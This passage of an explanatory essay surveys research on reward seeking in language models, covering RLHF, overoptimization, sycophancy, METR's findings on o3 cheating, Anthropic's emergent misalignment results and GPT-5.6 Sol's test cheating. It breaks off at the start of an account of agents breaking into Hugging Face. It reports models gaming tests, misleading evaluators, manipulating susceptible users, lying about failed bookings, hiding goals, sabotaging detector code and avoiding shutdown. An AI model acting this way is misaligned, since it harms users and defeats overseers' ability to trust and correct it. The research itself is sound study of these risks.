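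They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks,

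gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to include both preferences because a helpful model given only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. Højmark and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents described a certain style as required by European law, the model inferred that the leadership must approve of that law.

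To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership models in all four sets of tasks. The user model sided slightly with the grader in three of the four, which they attribute to that model's training. They may be right, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. That lean also means a change in the gap during training is better evidence than the gap's size at any one time.

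The gap in o3 did grow. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later copies favored the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the later copies hadn't just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

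### Keeping a promise because the grader likes honesty

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks, because the use of quotation marks harms nobody. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed this.

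| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 in the early copy and about 68 in the late copy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

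The late copy broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% is less alarming than it looks. The 9% is better evidence of reward seeking, because that copy believed that the leadership wanted the task done and that the grader would reward honesty, and it usually left the task undone. This comes fairly close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. But the documents may also have brought out some existing preference for honesty in the model, and the model did not tamper with the reward itself.

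The implanted beliefs are artificial, and the models didn't always recall them. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later copies absorbed documents better or thought for longer, and concluded that neither explained the increase. Their result is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model care more about what its grader wants, but it covers only one training run and mostly programming tasks.

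The change did not show in the models' reasoning. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late copies mentioned their graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of cases. Some reasoning about graders may never appear in words. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

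Models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one question of programming style, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, learning to cheat raised the gap only from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat can therefore come with a broader sensitivity to the grader's preferences, but the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

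These measurements can't separate the third kind of machine, which wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from the fourth, which needs that approval to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because their definition covers any model whose beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Both kinds would break the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task and keep it when the grader rewards honesty. They would behave differently once they believed that no grader could affect them any more.

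## What happened when systems were trained on human approval?

Language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the closest things anyone has built to the machine Hibbard proposed in 2001. Companies have trained many of them, so there is now evidence on a question that Hibbard and Yudkowsky could only debate in theory.

### How people's choices become a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explained how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. This step used about 13,000 training prompts.

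Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair shows which of two answers a person preferred. Another network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score r that fits these choices. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

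where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person chooses the first answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher, it gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1 lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Only differences matter, so the scores have no natural zero and nothing on the scale corresponds to the "maximally unhappy" value that Hibbard gave the dead.

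Finally, the language model answered new prompts and learned by reinforcement from

reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ its probability before this step)

The second term penalizes drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.5, an answer that scores 2 but is ten times as likely as under the starting model gets 2 − 0.5 × 2.30 = 0.85. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because too much training on the score leads the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original text training, which kept the model from losing other skills.

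### Which of Hibbard's designs is this?

Hibbard described a fixed recognizer in 2001 and one that keeps learning in 2004. RLHF has a counterpart for nearly everything in both designs.

| Step in RLHF | 2001 design | 2004 design |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns from human writing, then imitates good answers | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
| A reward model learns from people's comparisons | Simple machines learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language | Learning processes do the same and keep checking with the people they recognize |
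| The language model learns to earn a high score | Recognized happiness reinforces a more complex machine | Recognized happiness reinforces a second set of learning processes |
| People compare new answers and the reward model learns from them | No, the recognizer is fixed | Yes, continuously |
| A penalty discourages drift from the starting model | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |

Developers can repeat the comparisons and the reinforcement learning as often as they like. But most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between answers produced before the reinforcement learning, so its training was closer to the 2001 design.

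Hibbard eventually wanted to reward everyone's long-term life satisfaction, but InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's questions and didn't have to live with the results. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns a model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. During training, the researchers asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which was what the researchers "really care about".

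RLHF avoids one problem with Hibbard's 2004 design. His machine had to recognize humans before it could learn from their agreement, so it could mistake Yudkowsky's molecular speakers for people who agreed. InstructGPT was trained on ratings from contractors whose identities OpenAI knew, and it had no way to create more raters.

Training on human writing may matter even more, because it probably gives a language model a less alien prior than the one Yudkowsky feared in his example of 15 labeled pictures. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues thought it had generalized the notion of following instructions, although the comparisons did not require it to.

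### What worked

Human approval was a useful reward from the start. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Shane Legg, who had commented on *Magical Categories* nine years earlier, was a coauthor. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. This made it possible to teach a backflip, which people can recognize even though it would be hard to write a reward function for one. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

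On standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed.

Christiano and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small test of Hibbard's two designs. People normally kept comparing new clips while the agent learned. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the beginning, it captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during reinforcement learning, as Hibbard had in 2004.

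InstructGPT was a bigger success. The contractors preferred its answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters over the full GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also somewhat less toxic when asked to be respectful, but no less biased.

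InstructGPT's reward model came close to meeting Hibbard's condition that a recognizer be as accurate as a human. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others', the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. But that is the models' accuracy on ordinary answers, before any optimization has searched for answers that the reward model gets wrong.

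### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of searching for answers that a learned reward model scores highly. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

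The simplest way to search is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers look less and less like the starting model's typical ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this change, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. If d is its square root, the true reward follows

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

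| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 148 answers helps, but choosing from 22,000 loses a quarter of that benefit, and choosing from 24 million is no better than picking at random. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The table's last row, at 24 million, is well beyond that range.

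Two kinds of error explain the curve, and one is noise. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. Then half of any gain in the score is real and half is luck. Progress is slower than it looks, but under simple assumptions the true reward would still never fall.

The quality of the answers falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about unfamiliar ones. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the model may learn that longer is always better. A search for high-scoring answers then finds ones far longer than any that people compared. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments. It is the same problem as in Yudkowsky's smiley-face story, with length in place of smiles, though the harm here was just a bad answer.

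Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. More surprisingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the reward model any faster. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable machine automatically does more damage with the same reward model. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately fool its reward model. They warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

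In this setup, penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point worked like stopping the training early, and didn't give a better true reward at any given distance from that point.

For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues used it to predict the effect of collecting new human comparisons during training. If people provide them k times, the formula becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the peak moves k times further out and becomes k times as high, because each new reward model starts on the rising part of its curve. This is an argument for Hibbard's 2004 design over his 2001 design, but Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they noted that it must stop holding at some number of rounds.

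Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same shape of curve for methods such as direct preference optimization, which learn directly from comparisons. GPT-4's preferences stood in for the true reward. Exactly how the number of comparisons affects the curve is still an open question. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied that number but found no clean law for its effect.

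Each of these experiments treated one judge's preferences as correct by definition, but human judges can be wrong about what they are looking at. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from the early work on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Agreeing with the user

People tend to like answers that agree with them, and a model can earn approval that way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants consistently gave answers that matched the user's beliefs instead of true answers, which researchers call sycophancy. When people compared answers in existing datasets, they were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

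If raters slightly prefer agreement, a model can learn to agree with users much more often. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. That difference corresponds to raters preferring agreement 62% of the time. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5 ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. The model then agrees 76% of the time if β is 0.25, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1.

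*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes how comparisons produce a biased reward, which then shapes the model's behavior. It criticizes the earlier evidence for being mostly observational and often leaving unclear whether the reward or the training algorithm is responsible.

Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about what causes sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of models through their training. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly didn't drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with any later training did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later training includes imitating example answers, which happens before anyone compares answers, so the reward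 can't be the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation, using three models whose developers have published almost all the training data and every intermediate version.

These findings show that sycophancy did not originate with RLHF, but they don't make approval a better reward. In the example above, the model already agreed 30% of the time, and a reward that favored correction would have reduced that rate.

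The word "sycophantic" can also suggest more than experiments show. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which describes a motive. Most experiments measure only what the model says, and a model might agree with people because agreement is common in the text it learned from. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers hadn't checked whether people experience the behavior as sycophantic. Still, some of the behavior is bad by any standard. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of advice about personal relationships found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

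### More convincing and no more correct

When people haven't already made up their minds, a model can't get their approval by agreeing with them, but it can get approval for a wrong answer by making it look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this to real people.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, the model wrote a program, and students with experience in Python had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators earned more when they were right. They judged output from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

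| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on a public chatbot ranking | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

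The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators in the second row ended up doing worse than chance.

In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs tended to be harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In the reading task, the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and used invented statistics that evaluators found convincing.

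Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models did become more correct, and they misled people far less when they were wrong. So the problem was the human approval reward, which carried over the raters' weaknesses, rather than reinforcement learning.

The study used small models and strict time limits, and its programming reward was a stand-in for human judgment. It doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anybody. A method that almost perfectly detects a deliberately planted habit of writing bad code did little better than chance on these models. The models may have had nothing inside them resembling an intention to mislead, or the method may have failed to find it.

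Hibbard's dilemma between a failure of intelligence and a failure of friendliness fits this case badly, because the model had become skilled at persuading evaluators without getting better at the task they cared about.

### Two users in a hundred

A model has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But ordinary users reveal a lot about themselves, and they also give companies free feedback by clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on this kind of feedback, using other language models to simulate the users.

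They began with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Within a few rounds, it learned to get good feedback in harmful ways:

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | To encourage them |
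| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | The good mood that follows if they do it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Most people would not give a thumbs-up to a model that encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the therapy chats susceptible to such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from what they said about themselves, and behaved properly with everyone else.

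A hypothetical example shows why manipulating only susceptible users can increase a model's reward, and why this is hard to notice. Suppose independent users give good advice a reward of 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users give good advice 0.3 and encouragement 1. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives good advice averages 0.79, and one that always gives encouragement averages about 0.12. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice averages 0.804. Manipulation adds only 0.014 to the average reward, which would be easy to mistake for a small improvement in quality.

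Standard tests also failed to detect the behavior: when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Attempts to prevent the behavior only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but steered users away from making them.

Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the situation. It might have a distorted idea of people's welfare, or it might have learned to produce excuses, and we can't tell which from its written reasoning.

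The experiment's obvious weakness is that all its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback was sometimes unrealistic, especially for users who ended up happy because they had done something harmful. The experiment does show that if a few users reward harmful behavior and reveal who they are, ordinary training can teach a model to identify them.

### The GPT-4o update

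OpenAI soon accidentally ran a version of this experiment on real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

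The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked like an improvement alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users' memory settings may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This was the company's early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

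OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. But if users' approval has helped to train a model, their approval of the result is weak evidence that the training went well, because a model that had learned to please them would pass the same test.

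Two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It later trained against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a system card that describes a reward signal aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy.

Yudkowsky had predicted that a machine trained on approval would seem to work until it was too powerful to correct. GPT-4o seemed to work at first, but people corrected it within days. It had no power to stop them and, as far as anybody knows, no tendency to resist. The episode shows that approval is a poor measure of what people want, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would allow correction.

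### Is this the error Hibbard admitted?

The models in these studies misled people, which is less drastic than altering people to make them easier to satisfy, the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. Wen and colleagues' evaluators believed something false about one answer, but their standards stayed the same, so they would have withdrawn their approval if someone had shown them the mistake. Hibbard's altered people would still approve, because they really would be satisfied.

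The closest case to Hibbard's error is in Williams and colleagues' study, where a user wonders whether to try something harmful. The model changes what the user does, which leads the user to give better feedback. But the model was trained to account for feedback only one or two messages ahead, whereas in the earlier example of Hibbard's error, altering people increased reward only over more than 50 steps. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten messages, but the training became unstable and the models didn't become noticeably more harmful. None of these studies tested a system that could gain reward by changing people slowly.

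In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hibbard had made the same change in 2004. It is a sensible answer to flattery, since people may tire of a flatterer. But a system that learned to maximize satisfaction over months would have a reason to influence what its users find satisfying, as Hibbard's revised machine would.

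## What happened when systems were trained on automatically checked rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on rewards based on automatic checks of its output. If the model writes a program, tests can check whether the program works, regardless of what the model says about it. If the model solves a mathematics problem, another program can compare its answer with the right one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the method has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

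Without a human rater, a model gets no reward for sycophancy or for making its mistakes persuasive. But an automatic check covers only part of what people want, and a model can pass it without doing the rest.

### What the tests leave out

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts any list of numbers, but the tests try it on only three lists. A model can pass by writing a program that sorts, or by writing one that recognizes the three lists and returns stored answers, which is useless for any other list. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment whose checker has the same weakness. A model has to make a series of replacements, but the program checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, but it gives full reward to a wrong one if the last pair matches.

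Training in that experiment compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

As in the policy gradient formula, a positive advantage makes the model more likely to do the same again. With eight attempts and a reward of 1 for passing, the advantages might be:

| Results of the eight attempts | Correct solution | Attempt that fools the check | Failed attempt |
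|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one fools the check, six fail | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Task is impossible, one fools the check, seven fail | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All pass or all fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, training strengthens cheating exactly as much as honest work. In the second row, it strengthens only cheating, and does so more strongly because success is rarer. Developers may include impossible tasks by mistake in a large collection of hard ones.

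Researchers usually have to infer cheating from later tests because they have no correct score for each attempt during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using tasks with an exact checker. Its experiments train a small model against deliberately weakened checkers while the exact checker scores every attempt in the background. In every repetition, training against one lenient checker led to a worse true score than training on the exact reward, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Training against a second lenient checker made the true score even worse.

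Most of what people want has no exact checker, including the long-term life satisfaction that Hibbard wanted to reward. Developers can use another model as the judge, but models can learn to fool judges too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites evidence of a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth falls sharply once a program can no longer check the reward.

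### Models that knew they were cheating

By early 2025, leading models were cheating on tests in elaborate ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without help, collects examples from several developers' models, most of them from OpenAI's o3. In one METR task, o3 had to write a very fast program, and a scorer checked the program's output against the correct answer, which it had already computed. o3's program found that stored answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

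The rate of cheating depended on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring program, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different supporting software. METR looked for cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records. Each method missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be a good deal higher.

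METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then varied the instructions on another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR told it that scientists needed the results for research with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

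o3's reward hacking is evidence on Hibbard's 2006 question of whether a bad machine fails at intelligence or at friendliness. Earlier cases of reward hacking were easy to blame on ignorance. METR gives the example of an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without knowing what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. o3, however, could say what the user wanted and that its own plan was different, so at least on that task, it didn't fail for lack of understanding.

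But METR asked the question after o3 had made its plan, and a model can recognize a violation when asked about it without having considered it while planning. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended, so it may have misunderstood those tasks. METR also thought o3 might have treated the tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, and noted that even the version about scientists was contrived enough for the model to notice.

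People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. A few cheated more simply, such as by not starting the clock on time. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate check on five models, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often against instructions. Small changes to the scenarios affected the results considerably, however.

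This evidence doesn't directly show that rewards caused the cheating. METR's scores weren't used to train o3, so o3 must have already had the tendency to cheat when METR tested it. METR infers that cheating had been rewarded in similar tasks during training. That is plausible, particularly since OpenAI had seen a related model learn to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, but METR hadn't seen o3's training.

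### How cheating spread to sabotage

METR considered the cheating it had seen fairly harmless, because both the cheating and the failures of the resulting programs were obvious. But in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to deceive people and sabotage their work, although nobody had rewarded it for either.

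The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text. They taught it about several ways of fooling programming tests, either by training it further on invented documents that described these tricks or by describing them in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to the tricks. As expected, the model learned to use them.

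MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested the model for other kinds of misconduct throughout its training. Its results got sharply worse at about the time it learned to cheat. When they simply asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. In one example, it privately reasoned that its real goal was to break into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. It also cooperated with people who described malicious plans.

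In one test, the model was asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, as part of the research project itself. It deliberately weakened the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were 65% as effective as those from a comparison model. A developer who used such a model to check other models might not know that the checks were faulty.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using RLHF on prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved as an agent, when it took a series of actions with software tools. This training had made the problem harder to find, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that it was safe. Training on a wider range of situations worked better.

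Cheating on a programming test has no obvious connection with helping criminals. One possible link is that a language model has read about many people and fictional machines, and those that cheat their employers tend to be dishonest in other ways. Rewarding the model for cheating may strengthen that whole pattern of behavior. Earlier in 2025, researchers had seen a similar effect without rewards, when models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

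### Telling the model that it may cheat

If the explanation is right, cheating should lead to less of other kinds of misconduct when the model is told that cheating is allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they added a statement to the model's instructions that reward hacking was acceptable, for instance because it would help the researchers understand their tasks. The model still learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

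A rough calculation with Bayes' rule shows why a sentence might have so large an effect. Suppose the model could become either a character that ignores people's wishes or one that respects them, with starting odds of 1 to 100. Each act of cheating multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the first character is to cheat than the second.

| | Cheating is forbidden | Cheating is allowed |
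|---|---|---|
| Chance that the disrespectful character cheats | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that the respectful character cheats | 1% | 90% |
| Odds of the disrespectful character after one act of cheating | 1 to 2 | 1 to 100 |
| Odds after two acts | 25 to 1 | 1 to 100 |

The example fits what happened, although its numbers are invented and a network doesn't calculate these odds. When people have allowed the cheating, it isn't evidence about whether the model would go against their wishes, so training on it needn't make the model more likely to do so.

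Both versions of the model earned high rewards by cheating on the same kinds of task, but one sentence in the instructions made a large difference to what else they learned. This suggests that a bad reward does not have to produce a malicious model.

Inoculation prompting does not stop a model from cheating, and developers can allow a trick only if they expect it, or at least expect tricks of that kind. A model that works on a hospital's records can do a lot of damage by cheating, even if it has no ill will.

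### How far the result generalizes

The word "natural" in the paper's title is only partly accurate. The programming tasks were real, but the researchers chose ones that were vulnerable to cheating and told the model about the tricks in advance. In ordinary training, a model might never find such blatant tricks. The invented documents could also have taught the model to associate cheating with bad characters, although the misconduct also appeared when the researchers used instructions instead. The experiment shows that cheating can spread into serious misconduct under realistic rewards, but not how often this happens in the training of commercial models.

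Taylor, Chua and colleagues had found a similar effect in August 2025, in *School of Reward Hacks*. They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the evaluation of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem, and trained several models to imitate them. The models then gamed new kinds of evaluation and, when given a choice, preferred a less knowledgeable grader. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to avoid shutdown. Smaller models showed weaker effects.

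These models learned by imitation and never received a reward, so the experiment can't show what reward training does. Taylor and colleagues said their evidence was preliminary and needed confirmation with more realistic tasks and training methods. The experiment does suggest that what a model learns to do matters more than how it is trained.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a version of o3-mini that learned to fool programming tests during reinforcement learning, without any invented documents, and finds that this caused "some misaligned behaviors". The researchers also trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating and measured an internal feature associated with misconduct. The feature was more active than in models trained on honest code, but less active than in models trained on bad advice and code. This supports the idea that learning to cheat leads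 to other misconduct, though to a lesser extent than in Anthropic's experiment.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of over 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

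METR normally counts cheating as failure. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester ignores those five attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first is below half, so the choice determines whether tasks of this length are within the model's horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

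| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. When a model cheats on a task, no one can tell from the record whether it could have solved the task honestly.

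METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its documentation. The high rate fits the view that training on automatic checks rewards cheating, but METR wasn't testing for causes, and it pointed out that the wording of the instructions also affects the rate. A more capable model may also find more loopholes.

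METR drew some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, to reduce the pressure on it to hide its intentions, and METR thought that any worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR said it might worry more about a later model that appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication and block conclusions based on confidential information, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

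### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

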